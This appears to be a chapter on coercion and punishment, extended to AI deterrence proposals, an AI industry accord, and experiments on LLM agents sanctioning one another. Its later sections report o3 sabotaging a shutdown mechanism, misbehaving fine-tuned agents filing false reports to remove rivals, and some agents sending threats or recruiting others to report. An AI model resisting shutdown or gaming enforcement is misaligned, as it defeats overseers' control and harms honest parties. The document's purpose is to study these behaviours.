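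By late 2026 the EU had never used its anti-coercion instrument. Officials discussed it in 2025, when President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, but the EU made a deal with the United States and suspended retaliatory tariffs on about $100 billion of American exports, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 Trump threatened several EU members with rising tariffs over Greenland, a Danish territory that he wanted the United States to acquire. This was a clear case of coercion, yet the Associated Press (2026) reported that most of the 27 governments were sceptical about using the instrument, and they chose to talk first. Trump later softened his threat. The possibility of retaliation may have influenced him, but so may many other things, and we can't tell which did.

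Under the voting rule, the member states must first agree that coercion is happening, so a government that fears a trade war can stop the process before anyone proposes a penalty. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a think tank's policy paper of November 2026, proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion is happening and that the states keep control of the response. The Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, the French version, also calls for members to share the losses from retaliation fairly. This sharing would work like the ten traders' fund, which repaid the five who gave up trade.

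France and Germany asked in October 2026 for a faster trade tool, and the European Commission planned to propose one on 9 December. Under the French and German plan, the Commission could act unless 15 states with 65 per cent of the population voted to stop it, according to denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*. Suppose that governments representing 40 per cent of the population want to retaliate, 30 per cent object and 30 per cent abstain. Retaliation would be blocked under the existing law but would go ahead under the proposed rule, because abstentions would no longer count against it.

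But this tool is aimed mainly at China's trade surplus. In a joint letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (2026), the French and German leaders wrote of cutting off a trading nation that ignores calls to restore "fair trade conditions". China can reply that selling cheap goods is ordinary competition and that the EU is the one making threats. It has already threatened to retaliate. In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) accept that the EU needs new tools against unfair competition, but argue that it already has the tool it needs against coercion and lacks only the will to use it. China has also made narrow concessions, for example on exports of hybrid cars. In *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026), the law firm Steptoe interprets these partly as an attempt to split the more cautious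 EU members from the rest, as Bruges once did with the Hansa.

In 2023 Victor Cha, a political scientist and former White House official, proposed a broader alliance called "collective resilience". Countries that China had coerced would promise to retaliate together if it coerced any of them again. Each is weaker than China, but Cha calculated that their combined exports to China included more than $46 billion a year of goods for which they supplied over 70 per cent of Chinese imports. China could not easily replace those goods if the countries withheld them.

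Joint retaliation is difficult because one member can profit from another's loss. When China put heavy tariffs on Australian wine in 2020, French and Chilean producers were glad to sell more. China also controls supplies that the allies need, such as rare earths, and could withhold them from one member at a time. Members therefore need stockpiles and compensation to back a promise to retaliate. They also need to be willing to retaliate against their friends. Cha designed his alliance against China, but the Greenland threat came from the United States, which many of the alliance's likely members rely on for their defence.

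### Proposals to deter dangerous AI development

Some writers want states to deter any government or company from building AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems close to building such a system, its rivals will sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. This threat is meant to stop states from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

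The threat is easy to believe, because a state that fears domination would want to stop the project anyway. In Schelling's terms it is closer to a warning. But the same fear could lead a state to attack a harmless project. Suppose domination by a rival would cost a state 100, sabotage has an even chance of preventing it, and the expected loss from the sabotage, including retaliation, is 10. If q is the probability that the project would lead to domination, sabotage is worthwhile when

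½ × q × 100 > 10, or q > 1/5.

The state would therefore sabotage a project it thought was 75 per cent likely to be harmless. States would have to judge how close a secret research project is to success, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that everyone can see. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in 2025, and it is probably the strongest objection to the scheme. A government could act too late because it missed a real breakthrough, or start a war over one it imagined.

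An attack may also make the next project harder to detect. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq responded by starting a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to make their form of deterrence more stable, with clear rules about escalation and data centres built far from cities. States would still have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, and each would be judging its own rival.

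Another proposal would share the power to stop dangerous projects among many states. Members would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure sites under an international organisation. The organisation or any single member could halt dangerous work, which would make it hard for the organisation or any one government to use the AI to rule the others. Countries that don't lead in AI, such as France and Britain, could start the coalition and announce in advance what they would not tolerate.

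If any member can halt the work, however, the most nervous member decides for all. If each of 20 members independently has a 2 per cent chance of halting the work by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. A member could also extort payment for leaving the machines on. Requiring five members to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms from independent mistakes and make extortion harder. But if only six members were willing to act against a powerful offender, the offender could protect itself by winning over two of them. The leading AI powers also have the least reason to join, because they would have to give up their lead.

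Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks states should press one another toward agreements that benefit both sides. His essay *Coercive Cooperation* shares its title with Martin's book but makes a different argument. Drexler represents the choice between two great powers with these payoffs, with the first state's number first:

| | Second state seeks shared security | Second state seeks dominance |
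|---|---|---|
| **First state seeks shared security** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **First state seeks dominance** | 100, −100 | ±100, ±100 |

Drexler assumes that advanced AI could make both sides so rich that conquest would add little. If winning a race is worth 100, losing it −100 and shared security 95, a state that expects to win with probability p can expect 100p − 100(1 − p) from racing, which is more than 95 only if p is above 97.5 per cent. In his view, governments race anyway because they don't believe shared security is possible, their armed forces are used to planning for victory, and they fear the other side will cheat. A state that sees that shared security is better should therefore press its rival to accept it. Drexler prefers warnings about the dangers of the race itself to threats of punishment, because warnings are easier to believe and cause less resentment.

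The numbers depend heavily on what governments want. A government that valued victory at 300, perhaps because it hated its rival, would race if its chance of winning were above about 49 per cent. Drexler concedes that his figures may undervalue such wishes.

A more serious problem is that the table also contains a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds back, a state gets 100 by seeking dominance and 95 by holding back too. If the other side seeks dominance, a state gets −100 by holding back and an average of 0 by racing, assuming even odds of winning. The usual remedy is to punish the cheat in later rounds, but the loser of this race may have no power left to punish anyone. States would therefore have to detect a bid for dominance before it succeeded and be able to defend themselves against it. Drexler expects AI to provide the inspection and the defences, but nobody has yet built the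 technology his case depends on. Until governments can check whether a rival is holding back, they have reason to suspect a trick when it recommends restraint for their own good.

### A pact without penalties

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no mechanism for joint punishment. One stated aim is that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

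The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It names no common auditor or standard test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different checks. By December the companies had promised to have their teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. They also wanted the board committees that will judge their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

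The accord could still have some effect through existing laws. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people come to regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter if someone sues a company for negligence. American regulators can also punish a company for deceiving the public about its practices. But courts and officials would impose these penalties, and the other signatories have not promised to do anything if one of them breaks its word.

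Nvidia makes chips that several of the other companies depend on, and could in principle refuse to sell them to a company that dismissed its auditor. But the companies could not simply agree on such a boycott among themselves, because American competition law restricts joint refusals to deal, which rivals could use to shut one another out of the market. A lawful version would probably need a government to write the rule and an independent body to decide who had broken it.

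## Experiments on punishment among AI agents

So far the parties that punished one another have been people, or firms and governments run by people. Companies now also deploy AI agents, systems that act on their own toward a goal someone has set, and many compete for customers, attention or shared resources. Most use language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. People can't watch every interaction between these agents, so researchers have begun to test whether the agents punish defectors, whether punishment makes them cooperate, and whether they misuse it.

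The earliest work used simpler agents, which learned by trial and error which actions earned them points. In 2022 Raphael Köster, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues put such agents in a simulated landscape where one kind of berry was poisonous but slow to do harm. The agents became better at avoiding it when others punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement. But the designers gave agents points for punishing offenders, so the experiment couldn't show whether agents would punish if doing so lost them points.

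### Choosing to live with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models a version of the 2006 experiment in which most students ended up choosing a group with penalties and rewards. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members. In one of the groups, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. Each token spent either took 3 from the target as a punishment or gave it 1 as a reward. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all 20 tokens, and 40 if nobody contributed.

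The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. A free rider is an agent that gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (2006) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | almost none by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
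| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The reasoning models all contributed less than the other models, and three of them often free-rode. An o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is true of a single round. The agents that cooperated also used sanctions differently from people. Students punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

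Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't lead to cooperation and may undermine it. The table supports the first claim better than the second. o3-mini's average contributions rose with its reasoning setting, although free riding was also most common at the highest setting. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from one run each, and reasoning models differ from the others in more than their reasoning. The runs took place in early 2025, so all of these models are old.

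We also can't tell from the experiment whether sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose their own groups. A model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join the group with sanctions. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose that group but contributed only a little over half its tokens.

### When punishment lowered contributions

A better test of punishment is to give some groups the power to punish and withhold it from others. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5, a family of models that come in several sizes. The agents played the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. Average contributions in the last round, out of 20, were as follows:

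| Size of model (billions of parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Students in comparable experiments | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Punishment made the students give about 12 tokens more in the last round. At every size, it made the agents give slightly less.

Part of the reason may be that many agents punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Among people, such antisocial punishment is often revenge. The agents were not taking revenge, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" also made no consistent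 difference.

The agents also responded little to what happened in the game. Students who couldn't punish gave about 0.9 tokens less each round, as cooperators lost patience with free riders, while the agents' contributions stayed level or rose. When Teo told the largest model that it was in the last round, it nearly always gave its usual amount. Such an agent is unlikely to start cheating as the game ends, but penalties won't get it to give more.

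These results are preliminary. The paper is a working draft by one independent researcher, who tested a single family of models from 2024. The tendency to punish high contributors changed direction with model size, and its strength varied a lot with the wording of the penalty. The software also recorded a zero for any punishment decision it couldn't read, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than it recorded.

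### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agents in the first could reward as well as punish and nearly always chose to reward, while agents in the second could only punish and did so badly. The first study's most generous models also joined the sanctioning group by choice, whereas Teo gave agents a power to punish that they hadn't asked for.

Studies disagree more sharply about whether language models are selfish. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in a game about a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a pool. If they fall short, each has a probability p of losing everything it has kept. If everyone puts in an equal share of 20, each is left with 20. If nobody puts in anything,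 each can expect to end with 40(1 − p). That is more than 20 whenever p is below 1/2, so a group that cares about its earnings should put in nothing when the risk is that low.

Four of the five models paid about the equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, so paying achieved nothing. When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more, but they kept paying about the same. Most paid less in the riskless game once the instructions said that only their own payoff mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

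The o1-mini agents free-rode while these models overpaid, partly because their instructions differed. The disaster game's standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split, while the public goods prompt suggested no goal. At least two of the five newer models also ran without extended reasoning. In *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, recent models mostly defected in dilemmas they played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. Whether a model cooperates seems to depend heavily on how the situation is presented, so a result from one game is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another.

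The disaster game had no punishment stage, but it is relevant because a penalty deters by changing the payoff of an action. If a model can work out that contributing is pointless and contributes anyway, announcing a fine may not change its conduct much. Its operator may respond to earnings even when the model doesn't. Huynh and colleagues calculated which models would spread if operators kept copying whichever model earned the most. In a population of six, the model that contributed least won, because whoever contributes less always ends up with more than the others in the same group. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its share won when the risk was moderate or high, because it was more often in groups that reached the target.

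### Messages, votes and contracts

When people can talk before they fine one another, they need far fewer fines. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tried something similar with groups of four different models, which could each send a single word. In a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays only if everyone does it, messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent. The result was worse in a ten-round public goods game with punishment:

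| Each contributed token becomes | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 tokens | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 tokens | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 tokens | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 tokens | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, messages made the agents contribute more but earn much less. Extra contributions can only have raised the group's earnings before punishment, so the punishment must have caused the loss. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled they would cooperate became targets for punishment. At the higher multiplier everyone contributed, but this is a weak test of cooperation because, if the project's output is split equally among the four players, each gets back the whole token it put in.

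People in the human experiments also had much more than one word, because their groups could discuss whether to adopt fines at all. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, came closer to this by letting agents propose rules in ordinary language for the group to vote on. The agents fished from a shared stock that regrew between rounds. They could see how others had fared and give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. They had no table of payoffs, so they had to learn from the results what overfishing did.

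Groups that could neither vote nor see how others had fared lasted about 16 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or a member starved. Seeing how others fared added little, perhaps because agents copied neighbours who were doing well by overfishing. Groups that could only vote lasted about 27 rounds, or 38 if their members had started with selfish instructions. A shared rule seems to have helped, but not with every model, since GPT-4o groups that could only vote lasted about 17 rounds.

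It is unclear how much punishment contributed to this. Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation broke down faster once they switched punishment off, but they ran that test on simple programs following fixed formulas, not on language models.

*CoopEval* compared four other ways of sustaining cooperation: repeating the game, publishing reputations, letting a neutral mediator play on the agents' behalf, and letting agents sign contracts with payments that depend on what each agent does. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when agents faced partners unlike themselves. When a contract makes a defector pay, both sides have accepted the penalty in advance, which avoids arguments about who deserved it. But the game's software collected every payment automatically, and parties with no court above them would have to find their own way to collect.

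### False reports

The agents in these games could see exactly what the others had done. On a real platform somebody has to report an offence, and an agent can profit by reporting a rival that did nothing wrong. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated settings:

- In the advertising setting, agents post advertisements and simulated users vote for their favourites. The rules forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content, among other things.
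- In the chatbot setting, agents answer the same request in pairs, and users choose the better answer. The rules forbid harmful content and breaches of privacy.
- In the fishery, agents share a lake whose fish regrow, and can send public messages. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Each simulation ran for 15 rounds. An agent could report any other for breaking the rules, and at first a single report permanently removed the target. Half the agents were ordinary and tended to follow the rules. Ye and Steinhardt made the other half misbehave. In some runs they told these agents to win at all costs, and sometimes also hinted or said outright that they should misuse the reports. In other runs they gave the models extra training (fine-tuning) on bad advice and insecure code. This material was unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish, but earlier research had found that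 such training can lead a model to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

The fine-tuned agents received the same instructions to follow the rules as the other agents but broke the rules more often. In the advertising and chatbot settings, they also filed far more false reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report would get rid of a competitor, though nobody had trained or told them to use reports this way. In those two settings, the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as the rest, so the enforcement was nearly useless. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

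In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents mostly told the truth. A fishing agent loses fish to whoever is overfishing, so even a selfish one has good reason to report the real offender, whereas an advertiser gains when any rival disappears, innocent or not. Reports are therefore more trustworthy when the accuser suffers from the offence than when the accuser merely competes with the accused. The agents ordered to win at all costs were an exception, accusing one another so freely that most were gone within three rounds.

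To guard against false reports, Ye and Steinhardt had a very small, cheap language model check each report against the accused agent's recent conduct, and removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. But a false accuser lost nothing and could try again next round, so the researchers then tried removing any accuser whose report failed the check. That deters liars, as the Athenian fine for failed prosecutions did, but it also removes honest agents that make one mistaken report.

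Their preferred remedy gives each agent a reliability score:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).

v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a newcomer a score of 2/3. Setting k = 3 makes a false report count for more than a true one, and the term f(f + 1)/2, which equals 1 + 2 + … + f, makes each false report count for more than the one before.

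When agents report someone, the platform adds up their scores and runs a check only if the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer's score is high enough to trigger a check alone. An agent with one rejected report and none upheld has a score of 1/3 and needs another reporter to back it, and after two rejections its score is 1/6. An agent is never removed for a false report, and the only penalty is that its later reports count for less.

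The escalation is there to stop agents from filing true reports to build up credit and then spending it on false ones. The table shows how many upheld reports an agent needs to keep a score of 2/3 under different versions of the formula:

| Rejected reports | False reports count the same as true ones | False reports count triple | Triple, with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
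| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

Out of 300 reports, a careful liar could therefore slip in 100 false ones under the first version, 42 under the second and 9 under the third.

To compare the remedies, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each one removed rule-breakers without removing compliant agents. On their scale, 1 is what removing agents at random would achieve, and higher is better:

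| | Advertising, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Advertising, told to misuse reports | Chatbots, told to misuse reports | Fishery, told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove failed accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
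| Score, without extra penalties | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Score, with escalation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing failed accusers works very well against agents that lie constantly, because their false accusations soon expose them. But it did worse than chance among the fine-tuned chatbots. The escalating score was best or second best in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and misbehaviour that Ye and Steinhardt tested, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face. Their best mechanism removed compliant agents at half the rate of the original rule while catching the same share of rule-breakers.

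In a longer game, the escalating score would penalize honest agents heavily for occasional mistakes. If one in twenty of an agent's reports were wrong, its score would fall below 2/3 after about 120 reports and keep falling toward zero. The simulations were too short for this to matter, but a permanent platform would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

The results also measure which agents the platform removed, but not which it deterred. Removing offenders can protect the others without changing anyone's conduct, as a prison does by keeping a burglar off the streets. The traders' boycott was also supposed to deter raids by making them not worth attempting.

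### Tokens and real stakes

In all these experiments, the penalty was a smaller number in a simulated game. An agent working for a business might lose money, customers or its job, and its operator might retrain it to avoid the next loss. We can't tell from the games whether these real consequences would make punishment work better or worse. Teo's agents might respond to penalties if their operators adjusted them after each loss, but the fine-tuned advertisers might lie more skilfully if they had longer to learn what the checker missed.

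Public goods games are common in published research, so a model may also be repeating material from its training data rather than working out what to do. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly to make this harder. Small changes to an agent's instructions can also change its conduct. In another experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, agents played simpler games first, and another model wrote up strategic lessons from those games. When these lessons were added to the agents' instructions, the agents earned 153.6 on average in the later public goods game, compared with 251.1 when they were given bland advice such as to consider the options carefully. The lessons had led them to expect betrayal. A real agent's instructions and memory would contain much more than this, and any of it might affect the agent's conduct.

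The punishers in these games were also safer than most real ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the agents' names every round, and Teo's agents never learned who had punished them, so nobody could take revenge on a particular punisher. In human experiments, the benefits of punishment shrank or disappeared once targets could strike back. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few fine-tuned agents send threats to competitors or try to recruit others to file reports. An agent with access to real computer systems could also attack the checker, which their simulations did not include.

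### Institutions for agents

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers should test models together with the rules that govern them, because agents that behave well individually can still do harm as a group. It calls for institutions that make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than for more punishment, and warns that punishments can set off further punishments.

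Permanent removal after one upheld report is disproportionate and hard to reverse. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that platforms could instead suspend an agent temporarily or limit how often it posts, but note that milder penalties deter less. Suppose an agent earns 1 a round and is considering a violation worth 3, with 12 rounds left and an even chance of getting caught. The expected loss from removal is 6, which is enough to deter the violation, while the expected loss from a two-round suspension is 1, which isn't. A compliant agent that the checker wrongly convicts would lose 12 if removed and 2 if suspended. Penalties that start small and grow with each offence, as in the Japanese villages, would spare more innocent agents from severe punishment while still threatening persistent offenders with it.

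Gillian Hadfield, whose work with Weingast treats law as a public classification of wrongs, argues that AI agents need "normative competence", roughly the ability to find out which rules a community actually enforces and act accordingly. In 2024, Atrisha Sarkar, Hadfield and colleagues designed agents that learn from one another which of several authorities their group obeys. Once the agents agree on an authority, they can punish the same conduct, which Teo's agents failed to do. The same ability could also help a dishonest agent write a convincing false report, because doing so requires knowing the rules.

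Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, doubts that human institutions will work for agents without changes. Reputation and reciprocity depend on participants staying the same, but an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. A reliability score means little if the agent can return under a new name with its score reset to 2/3. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organisations behind the agents responsible, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

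Törnberg applies this to scientific publishing, where agents can produce papers much faster than anyone can review them. Operators would earn credits when their agents did adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. An operator that contributed nothing would run out of credits, so the scheme would exclude free riders without anyone accusing them. But it would also reward operators for quick, careless reviews, and he accepts that somebody would have to check the reviews.

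He proposes to test such rules on matched populations of agents, each under a different rule. This is much easier with agents than with people, since researchers can restart the same population and change only the rule. The comparison would have to include agents that try to exploit the rule, because a reporting system that works among honest agents can fail once some of them gain by lying.

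## What would make an AI system punishable

An actor is punishable when others can identify it over time, it has something to lose, and it changes its conduct to avoid that loss. A boycott deters the raider because the other traders know who it is and it would rather stop raiding than lose their trade. A ruined trader with no goods or customers can be identified but has nothing to lose. An AI system could fail to meet any of the three conditions.

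### Which system did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out cheaper agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the household's connection has been running through a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection.

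Investigators would want to know which person each agent was working for. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, and compare establishing it to the checks banks make on their customers. Thin identity is enough to sue a human. To punish an AI system itself, a court also needs "thick" identity, which means knowing which of these programs belong together as one lasting actor with stable goals. Otherwise the penalty may fall on the wrong system and deter nobody.

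They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty can misbehave without being punished until somebody learns to tell them apart. But suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The only way to deter the twins in that case is to treat them as one person and punish both.

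The same test applies to a system copied a thousand times. If the copies work on separate tasks and are indifferent to one another, they are a thousand actors, and punishing all of them for one theft is group liability. If they share a goal, they are one actor, and the penalty has to take something the system can't copy, such as money, computing time or a licence. Suppose the theft gains 4 for the shared goal. Deleting the copy that stole sets the others back by only 0.01, the cost of replacing it, but a fine of 10 on money they all use would deter the theft if courts imposed it more than 40 per cent of the time.

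It is hard to tell whether copies share a goal, because two of them can behave alike for different reasons and researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from the billions of numbers inside it. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. o3 resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that had already resisted did so more often when also told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. This suggests that some models act as if the survival of a copy matters to them, though they may only have been responding to more dramatic wording.

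The rules can also settle what a copy counts as. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, describe three possibilities:

| What the rules make of a copy | Who owes the work | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy | The copy |
| Extra capacity under licence | A temporary program with no account | The owner of the original |
| A successor | The original and its copies jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

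In Gurney and Morstatter's simulation, sixteen providers and sixteen copies completed 64 tasks under each set of rules. The computing work was identical each time, but punishment would work very differently depending on the rules. Under the licence, the program that owes the work has nothing to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on the licensor. Because every task succeeded, the simulation shows only that software can follow these rules, not whether they would deter anyone.

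### Systems that change or do not care

Developers often retrain their systems, so a system may have different goals by the time a court reaches a verdict. Company law offers a partial answer, because a company still owes its debts after replacing its whole staff. The law could likewise attach an AI system's debts to an account. This would settle who pays, but deterrence depends on what the system expected when it chose to offend.

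Suppose an AI system is in the raider's position and has a discount factor of 0.9. If one raid in four leads to a three-year boycott, the system's expected loss from a raid is 5.49, which is enough to deter a demand for 4. Now suppose there is an even chance each year that its developer will retrain it to pursue other goals. Any penalty after retraining falls on a successor whose success is worth nothing to the present system. This halves the system's effective discount factor to 0.45 and reduces its expected loss to 1.67, so raiding becomes worthwhile. Retraining could itself be a penalty for a system that tries to preserve its goals, but only if good behaviour would have prevented the retraining.

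The threat of deletion won't deter a system that does not care whether it continues to exist. Arbel and colleagues argue that such a system may still be punishable, because nearly every goal requires resources. A system trying to discover drugs needs computing time, and it can work out, without fearing anything, that a fine would leave it with less. This argument covers only systems whose goals reach beyond the date of the penalty. An agent concerned only with a task due in an hour loses nothing if a court empties its account tomorrow.

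The system must also respond to the prospect of loss. Arbel and colleagues think capable agents will, because they already adapt to obstacles, for example by switching tools when one fails. But an agent that works around a broken tool may still ignore a fine. In the public goods experiments with Qwen models, the power to punish did not raise contributions. Several newer models kept paying toward a shared target even when they could work out that paying was a waste. So a legislator would need evidence about the particular system before relying on fines to control it.

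### Who should pay

Under present law an AI system is somebody's property and has no money of its own, so its owner would have to pay any fine. Until 1846, English law confiscated objects that had caused a death, such as a cart that had run somebody over. Losing the cart could change only its owner's behavior. A company can be fined because it holds assets in its own name and its managers act to protect them. An AI system might also act to protect assets if the law allowed it to own any.

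The alternative to punishing the AI system is to make its user or developer pay for the harm, which works well when that person could have prevented it cheaply. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of doing damage of 100, and a check that costs 3 would cut the chance to 4 per cent. A user who is liable for the damage will run the check, because it lowers what they pay in damages from 10 to 4 on average. But if the only way to prevent the damage is to read everything the agent does, at a cost of 20, the user will skip the reading and pay 10 on average, so the victims are compensated but the harm continues.

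Arbel and colleagues compare this with a shop worker who commits murder. The law can hold the employer responsible for careless hiring or bad instructions, but it also punishes the worker, who knew the plan and could have dropped it without losing anything. Making people pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented can still have some deterrent effect, although Arbel and colleagues claim it has none. A user who expects to pay for such harm may use the agent less or buy a safer one, which gives developers a reason to build safer ones. The stronger argument against relying only on human liability is that the responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find.

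Their own proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", a company that AI systems run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their names. Everything the company did would carry a digital certificate, and the AI system in charge could give other agents limited permissions, for example to look at network settings without changing them, or to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its permissions. If an agent did harm under the certificate, the company would be liable, even if the agent had disobeyed.

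Arbel and colleagues expect this to solve the problem of thick identity too. The system in charge would have good reason to share control only with agents that shared its goals, because others might waste or steal the company's money. Companies that chose badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single actors. This is plausible in the long run, but human companies can survive for years while their staff embezzle. The law would have to deal with the harm in the meantime.

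The company also couldn't lose more than it owns. If it holds 10 and courts punish half of all thefts, the expected penalty is at most 5, so the threat deters only thefts worth less than that. This ignores any stolen money the company has to return. The owners would normally risk only their stake, though courts could pursue them further if they had put in too little capital or used the company for fraud. The scheme therefore probably needs minimum capital or compulsory insurance. It also needs registration to be expensive enough that a disgraced system can't start again under a new number.

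### Why each side might attack

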